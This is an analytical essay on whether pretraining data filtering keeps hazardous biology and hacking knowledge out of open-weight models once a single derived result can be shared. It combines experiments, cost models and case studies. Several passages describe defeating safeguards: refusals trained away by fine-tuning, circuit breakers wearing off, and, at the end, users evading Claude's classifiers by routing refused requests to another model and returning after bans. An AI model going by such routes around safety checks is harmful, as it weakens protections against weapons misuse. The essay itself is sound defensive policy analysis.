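# One-time derivation: what happens to pretraining data filtering once a hazardous result has been worked out and shared

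## What does filtering training data protect, and what would undo it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer gathers a very large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, and trains the model to predict each next word or piece of a word (a token) from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to reduce its errors. This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and the model gets most of what it can state about chemistry or Roman history from it, along with whatever the collection held on weapons and computer break-ins. Pretraining data filtering removes documents or passages on a hazardous subject from that collection so that the model never learns them.

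After pretraining comes fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on chosen examples. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into an assistant, and to make the assistant decline dangerous requests. A model that declines still has the knowledge, though, and anyone who can fine-tune it again can usually make that knowledge accessible. How much this matters depends on who has the weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines and users send questions over the internet, so the developer can screen the traffic, close accounts and repair a safeguard that fails. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, modify and keep, and nobody can recall the copies.

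Filtering is attractive mainly because of open-weight models. Someone who downloads one can train away its refusals in hours, but they have to find any knowledge the model never learned and add it themselves.

### How a filter works

The fullest public account of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers wanted to filter out "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning harmless biology that overlaps with what a weapon-maker would want to know. They had a language model extract a list of telling terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects. A simple program then searched every document in the training collection for those terms and kept any document that contained fewer than two. About 92% of the collection passed at this step, which took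 almost no computation.

A keyword list flags harmless documents too, because a word like "pathogen" appears in kitchen hygiene leaflets as readily as in virology papers. So in a second stage, a small model called a classifier reads each flagged document as a whole and scores how likely it is to belong to the unwanted subject. The pipeline removes documents that score above a set threshold and returns the rest to the collection. The developer then trains a new model from scratch on what remains. The classifier used under 1% of the computing that this training needed.

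The classifier is optional, and O'Brien and colleagues used it less in these experiments than the pipeline diagram suggests. For the main body of training text, they used only the keyword list and removed every document it flagged, 8.42% of the total, because they preferred losing good documents to letting bad ones through. They used the classifier in only one milder variant, and only for the last stretch of training, when developers give the model a richer mix of specialist text.

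### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, differing only in how the training data was filtered. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a stand-in for hazardous biology. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they made two stricter versions. One dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. The other measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

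The filtered models did no better than chance on the separate-answer version. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts how an already trained model processes hazardous text, lowered scores further. Filtering did not reduce scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

The more important result is that the filtered models' scores stayed well below the unfiltered model's throughout fine-tuning meant to put the knowledge back. The team fine-tuned the models on the documents they had used to build the keyword list, for about 10,000 weight updates (steps) and 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, also wore off quickly under fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology, while the filtered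 models' scores did not change.

The 10,000-step attack took little computing, about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think the obstacle is obtaining the text to train on. Building the WMDP questions and documents, which are harmless proxies, cost more than $200,000, and a truly hazardous collection would presumably require rarer expertise. If so, the durability of a filtered model depends largely on how scarce good hazardous text is, and that can change after the developer has released the weights.

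These results have other limits. The team trained the models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the public test, which left them weaker than other open models of their size. Multiple-choice questions measure recall, and a model with stronger reasoning might reconstruct from ordinary biology some of the knowledge these small models lacked.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran a comparable experiment on material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared several kinds of classifier and chose a small fine-tuned one, because the classifier that scored best on their labelled examples needed too much computation to run over a whole training collection. They trained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of examples,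 one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. Filtering lowered accuracy on a hazard test drawn from WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless subjects.

Anthropic correctly describes this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. Chance is 25%, so the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points, leaving two thirds of a small advantage. Because the unfiltered model scored so close to chance, the result is weak evidence of how much a filter would take from a strong model. Chen and colleagues left the question of how easily fine-tuning could restore what the filter removed for later work.

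Filters miss some hazardous knowledge partly because it can be scattered through documents that are mostly about other things. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Keeping French out by deleting documents would have meant deleting many English ones. They propose filtering individual tokens instead. A classifier marks the unwanted tokens in a document, and the training procedure either ignores them when it updates the weights or replaces them with a blank marker.

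They tested this on medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, blanking out tokens caused a 7,000-fold loss of compute efficiency on medical text, meaning that an unfiltered model would have predicted such text just as poorly after one seven-thousandth of the training compute. Deleting whole documents caused about a 30-fold loss. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. The loss also grew with model size, which is encouraging for the use of filtering on larger models, though 1.8 billion parameters is still tiny by current standards.

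The figure of 7,000 compares two ways of using pretraining compute, so it doesn't measure how much harder it is for someone to get the missing knowledge. An attacker would fine-tune the finished model instead of repeating its pretraining. When Rathi and Radford tried this, the token-filtered model needed about 13 times as much medical text to reach the unfiltered model's level as a model that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", a procedure for suppressing knowledge after training. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. These margins are useful but far smaller than 7,000, and they again assume that the attacker has a good supply of text on the subject.

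### Filtering in a large open model

Most leading developers do some filtering, but few publish how much they remove or what it achieves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI was an exception. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models. Moonshot had removed material on computer attacks from the training data, and it reported how the model compared with a version trained on unfiltered data.

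Three accounts together suggest that Moonshot AI filtered the later stages of training and left Kimi K3's original pretraining as it was. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says the filtering covered the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks that reward a model for success. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter account of the announcement, specifies that the security material in the corpus was in the "mid-training" data, the richer mix that follows the main pass over general text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. Such filtering is related to pretraining data filtering but weaker, because the new model starts from whatever K3 had already learned.

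The effect was modest. Moonshot's in-house test measures whether the model can write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%. The predecessor, K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training therefore raised the score by 57 points and the filter lowered it by fewer than ten, though that was enough to double the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%.

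Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as AsiaOne quotes it. Moonshot said that closed models already available to the public were ahead of K3.1 Pro. The company had promised the weights by 4 November, and on 5 November TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Moonshot can no longer add to whatever protection the removals give in copies that people have already downloaded.

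The biology filter reduced scores to chance level, while the hacking filter barely lowered them. Differences of scale, stage and test partly explain this, and the subject probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and less well on general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from almost anything. Skill at finding software flaws seems to fall in between. It depends partly on particular facts and partly on understanding how programs work, so a model that programs well enough can work out much of what the filter withheld. Moonshot deliberately kept the general coding data. According to Maier, the company found that hacking skill rose steadily as it scaled up the later training, though no one had set out to teach the model to hack.

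### Unobtainable or expensive

That possibility separates two aims that are often both called "protection". A developer may want to make a result unobtainable, so that nobody can get it with the model's help, however much they spend. Or the developer may want to make it expensive enough that most people who would misuse it give up or run out of money first.

Filtering is badly suited to making information unobtainable. A filter deletes documents from one developer's collection but leaves them on the internet and in libraries. It can also delete only what somebody has already written, so at least one person knew any result stated outright in the deleted pages before the developer began. Even a perfectly filtered model can use such a page if a user pastes it into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues confirmed with an open-book version of their test.

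Making a result harder to work out is a more realistic aim, and the experiments support it. The most interesting cases are results that no accessible source sets out in usable form. The pieces may be scattered across specialist papers, or nobody may have taken the last step. An unfiltered model gives its user fluent help with the groundwork, while a user with a filtered model has to supply the groundwork, which takes money, time and skill. Here, derivation means working out a result that is missing from one's sources, whether by reasoning or by experiment and with or without an AI model. The derivation cost is the money, time and skill this takes without a filter. A filter multiplies that cost by some factor.

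Factoring is a harmless example of such work. Suppose we want to find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to give 8,051. The obvious method is to try dividing by the primes in order, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 22 fail, but the twenty-third, 83, divides it exactly, giving 83 × 97. This takes a few minutes with a pencil, but the work grows very fast with the length of the number. Trial division has to search up to the square root, so for a 600-digit number whose two prime factors are about equally long, it runs through something like 10³⁰⁰ candidates. Mathematicians know much better methods, but even with those, factoring such a number is vastly harder than multiplying its two factors together.

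Now suppose someone manages to factor the number and writes the two factors on a postcard. Anyone who reads the postcard has the answer and can check it with one multiplication. The reader needs no number theory, almost no computer time and no help from the person who did the work, and can copy the postcard for anyone else who wants it.

Suppose a librarian had removed every book on factoring methods before the search began. The search might have taken ten or even a thousand times as long, but this would have made no difference to the readers of the postcard, because the effort required of them didn't depend on how long the search took.

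Real hazards will usually be harder to check, share and use than the factors of a number. Anyone can check a pair of factors by multiplying them, and they fit on two lines and take no skill to use, whereas a laboratory procedure may be hard to verify, long and difficult to carry out. Factoring is the extreme case, in which copying the result takes almost no effort, and much of the dispute is about how close a given hazard comes to it.

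### The brittleness argument

The case against relying on filtering generalises the postcard. It has four premises.

1. Someone will derive the result, in spite of the added cost.
2. That person or group will release it, by publishing, posting or privately sharing it, by losing it to a thief or by training it into a model.
3. Once released, it will reach people and models that lacked it.
4. They will be able to use it at little cost.

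If all four hold, the filter imposes extra work only once, on the first person to derive the result. Everyone later needs only the small effort of finding and applying what that person found. The protection may therefore hold completely for years and then, for that one result, disappear within days of a release, rather than weakening gradually as more people attack it.

Some safeguards hinder every user separately. If a dangerous device needs a scarce material, the hundredth builder has to obtain it just as the first did, and the ninety-nine earlier successes help little. According to the brittleness argument, filtering is different because it withholds information, which can be copied. The experiments of O'Brien and colleagues and of Rathi and Radford report impressive increases in the difficulty of recovering knowledge, but they leave open how long that difficulty lasts for people who are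 in touch with one another. Each experiment gives the attacker a fixed supply of text and measures how much effort it takes to teach the model from it. Neither covers the case where someone else has already done the hard part and posted a clean summary.

The argument needs every premise, so a defender of filtering has to refute only one. The first depends on how many people are both able and willing to attempt the derivation. Enough capable people trying for long enough will probably complete even a very difficult one, but for some results there may be few such people. Kimi K3.1 Pro gives this premise some support where the result is a piece of software, since the trimmed model still wrote working attacks on four tasks in five, but it gives none for results that need a laboratory. The second premise does not follow from the first, because a person who succeeds may have every reason to keep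 quiet, and history has examples of both silence and publication. The third depends on search tools, on what developers put into their next training collection, and on whether anyone has the power to take the result down. The analogy with factoring is easiest to challenge on the fourth premise. If the written result is only part of what a user needs, later users must still do most of the original work, and the filter may still matter to them.

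Even if every step of the argument holds, filtering is still useful, because the time before the first release may be very valuable. Showing that derivation is hard isn't enough to defend filtering, since the argument already allows for that. The following sections work out how much it helps to make derivation harder when a single success can serve everyone, and then test the premises.

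## How much is a higher derivation cost worth if one success can be shared?

Suppose that N actors, each a person or a group, want the same missing result. Each actor's derivation cost is D without a filter and kD with a filtered model, where k is the filter's multiplier. As long as the actors work separately and share nothing, doubling k doubles the derivation cost for every actor.

Now suppose that the first actor to succeed posts the answer. The others can stop deriving and pay only the reuse cost, r, which covers finding the posted result, checking it and applying it. The average cost per actor becomes

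(kD + (N − 1)r) / N

As N grows, the first actor's kD makes up less and less of this average, which tends to r. The multiplier k drops out.

Only the first actor pays the higher derivation cost, kD. If kD is $1 million and reusing the shared result costs r = $10, every later actor pays $10, starting with the second. The average cost per actor falls much more slowly. It is still about $1,010 across a thousand actors, and it takes a million actors to bring it down to $11.

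All this holds only if r is the same with and without the filter, as it is for the factors on the postcard. If a later user needs a model's help to apply the result, and the filtered model lacks the background to help, r still reflects part of the filter's effect.

### A good that use does not deplete

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, asked whether competitive markets would pay for enough research. His answer depended on how information differs from other commodities. Unlike a ton of coal, a production method isn't used up when a factory uses it, so other factories can use it too. Passing information on often costs very little, and any one buyer can reproduce it and end the seller's monopoly. Arrow doubted that law could fully prevent this, because using information productively reveals at least part of it and employees take it with them when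 they change jobs.

Because information is easy to copy, inventors may be unable to charge for their results, and Arrow argued that they will then invent too little. Easy copying is also a problem for a developer who filters training data to keep hazardous information scarce, since the information stays scarce only until someone who has it shares a copy.

Arrow's analysis also gives some support to filtering. If everyone expects to copy the result for ten dollars, nobody motivated by profit wants to spend the million dollars to derive it. Arrow expected private firms to underinvest in research partly for this reason, and in basic research most of all. But he also noted that universities, governments and private individuals did most basic research, often for motives other than profit. Such an actor might derive a hazardous result whether or not anyone would pay for it.

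### An invented example

The filter's effect before anyone shares the result depends on how many actors can afford to derive it. Suppose 1,000 actors are interested. Without a filter, deriving the result costs D = $10,000, which 300 of them can afford. The filter multiplies that cost by 100, to $1 million, which only 2 can afford. Once someone shares the result, reusing it costs $10, which all 1,000 can afford.

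By this count, the filter works very well until somebody releases the result. It cuts the number of actors who can obtain the result from 300 to 2. One release then raises that number to 1,000, including 700 who could not have derived the result even without the filter.

Suppose that every actor capable of the derivation completes it and then has a 5% chance of releasing the result, on purpose or by accident, independently of the others. With 300 capable actors, the chance that all of them keep it to themselves is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million, so a release is practically certain. With 2 capable actors, that chance is 0.95², or about 90%, so the chance of a release is only about 10%. A filter that reduces the number of capable actors this much therefore makes a release much less likely, although it is worthless after one happens.

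On average, about 99 actors end up able to obtain the result in the filtered case, compared with practically all 1,000 in the unfiltered one. The actual number is always either 2 or 1,000, so a plan for about a hundred capable actors would fit no possible outcome.

The filter's benefit depends heavily on p, which is hard to know in advance:

| Chance that a capable actor releases the result | Chance of any release without the filter (300 capable actors) | Chance of any release with the filter (2 capable actors) |
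|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95% | 2% |
| 5% | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 20% | over 99.99% | 36% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 75% |

If each remaining actor is as likely as not to release what it finds, having only two of them helps little. The filter removes the most risk when each actor rarely releases but at least one of 300 still would. In this example, that means a p of one or two per cent.

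### The wait for a release

The table covers whether a release ever happens, but it also matters when. Suppose there are n capable actors at any time and that each derives the result at a rate of λ per year. A λ of 0.1 means one success for every ten years of trying, on average. Together they produce nλ successes a year, and a fraction p of those successes leads to a release. The expected wait for the first release is therefore

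1 / (nλp)

With λ = 0.1 and p = 5%, 300 capable actors produce 1.5 releases a year, so the expected wait is eight months. If the filter reduces the number of capable actors to two, the expected wait becomes 150 times as long, or 100 years. If it also slows down those two, λ falls and the wait grows further.

If the expected wait for a release is a hundred years and the rate is constant, there is still about a 10% chance of a release in the first decade and an even chance of one within 69 years. The formula also assumes that attempts continue because new actors replace those who succeeded and kept quiet. If the same two actors each decide once and never reconsider, the chance of a release never rises above the 10% in the table.

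### If derivation gets cheaper every year

The hundred-year figure also depends on prices staying fixed, and the price of AI work has been falling very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

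Suppose that derivation costs fell at the same pace. A filter that multiplies costs by k then holds out for

ln k / ln 13 years

before a user of a filtered model pays what a user of an unfiltered model pays today. For k = 100 this comes to about 1.8 years. Since the formula uses the logarithm of k, making the filter ten times as strong adds only about 11 months, and it adds the same 11 months whether k goes from 10 to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. When costs fall steadily, even a very large multiplier amounts to a fairly short delay.

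To apply this to the invented example, suppose each tenfold fall in price lets about 12 times as many actors pay, which fits both the 2 actors at $1 million and the 300 at $10,000. If λ and p stay the same, the chance of a release now reaches 50% after about 1.9 years instead of 69. Without the filter, it would have reached 50% in under four months, so the filter delays that point by about a year and seven months.

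Derivation costs will probably fall more slowly than this, mainly because AI may account for only part of them. If $600,000 of the million goes on laboratory staff, materials and failed attempts, the derivation would still cost $600,000 even if AI were free. Cheaper AI would reduce the cost much more for a result that someone can reach by reasoning alone.

The 13-fold figure is also an average over very different rates. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that level, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. A 100-fold multiplier would last 1.1 years at the first rate and 3 years at the second. The rate also differed by subject. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives an overall fall of about 47% a quarter, while the summary gives 39–43% for games and 50–52% for mathematics. Earlier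 estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes estimates of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. At the slower rate, the multiplier would last nearly four years.

A broader measure of prices shows a much slower decline. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for AI models that handle text and code, and adjusted them for each model's capability, estimated from its benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. At that rate, prices would take about nine years to fall enough to offset a 100-fold multiplier. This adjusted price did not fall at all from January to July 2026, and Zhu could not establish any fall in the price per completed task, which is closer to what someone deriving a result would pay.

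The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Epoch AI followed the cheapest model that could reach each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. An actor on a tight budget will look for the cheapest model, so Epoch AI's rate is probably more relevant. Zhu's per-task series includes only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's data, and Zhu accepts that it can't test the decline Epoch AI reports. But benchmark questions have a known answer and a clear end. Someone deriving a new result also has to pay for dead ends and for finding out which of several plausible answers is right.

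The fall in Zhu's data also came in steps. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, as models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the market. A filter might keep most of its effect for a year, then lose much of it in the month when a cheap new model appears. It would lose less if the new model's developers had filtered the same subject. The figure of 1.8 years looks like a fast case, plausible for a result that needs only reasoning but probably far too short for one that needs a laboratory.

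### Where the calculation could go wrong

The example treats each actor's decision to release as independent, but real actors influence one another. They may belong to the same profession, follow the same norms and watch what happens to the first person who breaks them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a norm of secrecy holds and nobody releases anything, and a 10% chance that the norm has collapsed and each capable actor releases with a probability of 50%. The average p is still 5%, but the chance of a release is 10% without the filter and 7.5% with it. The filter lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 90 when the actors were independent. Reducing the number of capable actors does little to lower the risk when they tend to all release or all stay silent.

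Actors may also succeed at about the same time, since they draw on the same published work. Arrow called earlier information the major input to invention apart from the inventor's talent, and linked this to the fact that inventors often arrive at the same thing simultaneously. One new paper could therefore bring the result within reach of several actors at once. Actors can also pool money, so ten with $100,000 each could together fund a million-dollar derivation that none could afford alone.

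Much also depends on how many very rich actors there are. In the example, only one in 12 of those who could pay before can still pay after a tenfold rise in price. If wealth were more unequal, so that about one in three could still pay after each tenfold rise, the same filter would leave 30 capable actors instead of 2, and the chance of a release would be 79% instead of 10%, with k and p unchanged.

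Unequal power of this kind is a common assumption in work on deliberate harm. *Who Should We Fear More* models the steps leading to a biological release and assumes that actors' power follows a power law, with many weak actors and a few very strong ones. In that model, a powerful actor is the likely perpetrator of a release, even though weak actors are far more numerous. Something similar should hold for first derivations. Raising the price from $10,000 to $1 million excludes hobbyists and small groups, but not a government that wants the result.

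The least certain quantity is k. Measuring it would require comparing the cost of deriving the same result with a filtered model and with an unfiltered one, but the published filtering experiments measured other things. Rathi and Radford's 7,000-fold figure, for instance, is a loss of training efficiency. When they put common health questions to the token-filtered model, another AI model judged its answers a tenth as correct and a quarter as relevant as the unfiltered model's. Neither result measures how much an actor would have to spend to make up for what the filtered model lacks, and a medical textbook might supply much of it cheaply.

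A better test would give matched teams the two versions of a model and a harmless problem whose answer is missing from both versions' training data, and compare what the teams spent. It would have to include teams with different backgrounds, because k surely varies from person to person. Specialists are among the most likely to succeed first, and they already know much of what the filter removed, so they may hardly notice its absence. If only 5 of the 300 actors in the example were specialists with a k of 1, there would be 7 capable actors instead of 2, and the chance of a release would rise from 10% to 30%.

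If one developer filters a subject thoroughly and another releases an equally capable model without filtering it, an actor with access to both will use the second. The relevant k is therefore the one for the least filtered model that is good enough for the job.

### Results made of several pieces

The analysis so far assumes that one release gives everyone the whole result. But many hazardous results require several findings or techniques, and a paper may supply only one. If the pieces have derivation costs D₁, D₂ and so on, a later actor's total cost is r for the released piece plus k times the derivation cost of each piece still missing.

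Suppose the million-dollar result in the example consists of three pieces that cost $900,000, $80,000 and $20,000 to derive with a filtered model. If someone releases the cheapest piece, the rest still costs $980,000, and the number of actors who can afford it stays at 2. Releasing the $80,000 piece as well changes almost nothing. But if someone releases the $900,000 piece first, the remaining cost falls to $100,000, which about 25 actors can afford.

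Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, reach the same conclusion without the arithmetic. They advise scientists that a "piece of the puzzle" is less hazardous the more of the other pieces remain unknown, and that the hardest pieces to discover are the most hazardous, because they save a bad actor the most work. They add that the hardest piece may be a technique with broad uses or tacit knowledge (skill that written instructions don't fully convey), rather than an experimental finding. Posting a document would not release tacit knowledge, so k would still matter for later users as long as a better-informed model could help them acquire the skill.

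The order of releases also matters. Once the two cheaper pieces are public, releasing the $900,000 piece raises the number of capable actors from 2 to 1,000. The last person to publish may therefore do far more damage than the earlier ones, even though the final result needs all three contributions. A partial release can also become more dangerous without further publication, as the missing pieces get cheaper. Lewis and colleagues so advise judging information by its likely future hazard as well as its present one, especially when it depends on a technique that will soon cost much less.

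Removing steps also changes who is likely to succeed. *Who Should We Fear More* finds that as a biological release requires fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as its likely source. As an invented example, imagine that a strong actor has a 90% chance of completing each step, a weak actor has a 50% chance, and there are a hundred weak actors for every strong one. With ten steps, the strong actor succeeds about 35% of the time, and the hundred weak actors together can expect about 0.1 successes. With two steps, the strong actor's chance roughly doubles to 81%, while the weak actors' expected successes rise about 250-fold to 25.

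### Who gains most from a release

A release mainly helps actors who are capable enough to apply the result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this range the "Goldilocks zone" of capability in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a paper on when publishing research makes misuse easier. A release only saves money for actors who could have derived the result themselves, and it doesn't help those who couldn't use the result if they had it.

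The width of the zone depends on the knowledge. In what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so the zone stretches almost to the top of the range. In the "script kiddie" case, named after unskilled hackers who run other people's programs, applying the knowledge takes very little ability, so the zone stretches towards the bottom. A working attack program for a software flaw is an example. Lewis and colleagues give nuclear weapons as a contrasting example, because only large, state-like actors could build one even with perfect knowledge.

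In the invented example, everyone can apply the result, so the zone contains every actor who can't derive it, which is 700 actors without the filter and 998 with it. A filter increases the number of actors who would gain from a release because it leaves fewer who can derive the result themselves. A successful filter therefore makes releases rarer but each one more consequential, and facts that were once easy to rediscover become more dangerous to publish.

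The mix of actors also matters. Lewis and colleagues think people can share easily discovered information widely if they expect only a few, highly sophisticated bad actors, since those actors probably know it already or could work it out. Publishing even easily discovered information can be risky when there are many unsophisticated actors, because many of them would never have found it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly warn against judging a publication only by its effect on the most capable attackers, such as states that employ their own researchers. They also point out that attackers may share their discoveries with one another, so a result can spread through the zone without any public release.

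Who benefits also depends on what someone releases. For research on AI, Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish the scientific idea, the computer code and the trained model. The idea helps highly capable actors who nearly found it themselves. The code helps less capable ones, since the experts could have written it from the paper. The trained model helps those who couldn't pay for the training. A bare statement that some method works might therefore help only a few of the 998 actors, while a finished tool might help nearly all of them. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that a publication without code or practical tools often prompts further work that makes it easier to apply, so even the bare statement can eventually help more of them.

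## Who would derive a hazardous result first, and would they release it?

A filter makes a derivation harder only for people who depend on a filtered model. In most of the invented example of a thousand actors, all of them depended on one, and everyone who succeeded was equally likely to release the result. Neither assumption fits the people most likely to succeed first.

### Who could get there first

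Scientists doing ordinary research are the most obvious candidates to derive a hazardous result first. They have training, colleagues, laboratories and specialist papers, and some of them come across such a result while looking for something else. Lewis and colleagues recount that in 2001 an Australian group working on ways to control mouse populations found that an altered mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. This alarmed biosecurity experts because mousepox is related to smallpox. Filtering a language model's pretraining data would not have slowed that group, and another group at the same institution thought the result had been predictable.

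Governments can hire such scientists and train their own models on whatever text they like. They also hold secret results that no web crawl has collected.

An AI developer could also be the first to derive a hazardous result, because a developer that filters the models it releases may have unfiltered ones in house. Moonshot AI and the researchers who ran the filtering experiments all trained an unfiltered version for comparison. Developers also employ people to look for dangerous abilities in new models before release, so a safety tester could be the first person to see a hazardous result.

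Everyone else chooses among the available models, so the filter's full multiplier applies only to people who can't get a good enough unfiltered one. These people will derive a hazardous result first only if the other groups miss it or have no interest in it. A filter can therefore do little to delay a result that scientists or governments are already pursuing, though it might cause a much longer delay if only attackers are interested in the result.

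### Results that no text contained

Deleting text from pretraining data protects far less because models can do more than repeat what people have written. In 2026, AI models solved famous mathematical problems whose solutions were not in any book or web page. On 20 May, an internal OpenAI model settled the planar unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of such pairs grows as a fixed power of n above 1, later determined to be 1.014. Erdős had conjectured that no fixed power above 1 was possible.

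Harder problems soon followed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers since 1859. Navier-Stokes and Riemann are both on the Millennium list, and experienced forecasters had given only a 10% chance that another problem on it would be solved by the end of the year.

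Alpöge wrote the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the result.

These proofs show that a model can derive a result that no text contains. They are much weaker evidence about how much harder a filter would make such a derivation, because nobody had removed the vast published literature in number theory and analysis that the models could draw on. In the Riemann case, an expert also worked with the model throughout.

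The same events suggest that one actor's silence may not delay a result for long. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Tristan Buckmaster posted about his own progress on Navier-Stokes, made with Alpöge, only hours before OpenAI's announcement. Months before Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival proof with other mathematicians. Masullo wrote the 900-page draft without AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. However, famous problems attract unusually many people, and a hazardous result may interest far fewer.

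A developer can also hold new results before outsiders see them. In late September, Torres (2026), in *No. 027*, a newsletter on AI in science, reported that nine researchers, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, had formed a group to advise OpenAI on releasing a batch of unpublished machine-made results. OpenAI had the results while people outside were still discussing the terms of release. A developer that found something hazardous could use that time to decide against releasing it.

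### Results that need a laboratory

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because solutions are so easy to check. A system can generate thousands of candidates and keep the ones that pass. By contrast, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Working scientists report the same difficulty. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. Automated laboratories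 could eventually clear the backlog, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says they can still run only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

Models are also still poor at deciding which experiment to run. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics laboratories. In each task, an AI agent received everything the laboratory knew at some point and had to propose the next step. The researchers scored each answer against 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria.

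That score may be too harsh, since a laboratory's actual decision isn't always the only good one, and each agent tried each task only once. More importantly, the agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. If so, AI will help experienced biologists more than novices.

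Torres describes a discovery with a similar division of labour. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of genetic sequences for 21 hours and identified a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and don't yet know what the system does. Someone with a laboratory and experienced staff will almost certainly be the first to derive hazardous results of this kind.

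### Anthropic's five biology cases

Some of these people already use commercial AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one involved how certain viruses evade the immune system, and two involved toxins that might also yield medicines. At least four of the projects had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

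These cases show how determined users respond when a model won't help them, although Claude is a hosted model and the safeguards were classifiers that screen conversations, not pretraining filters. In one case, the classifier blocked a request for help writing a grant application, sent through a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, and the operator was back within days. In the terms used earlier, these users switched to the least restricted model that was good enough for the job.

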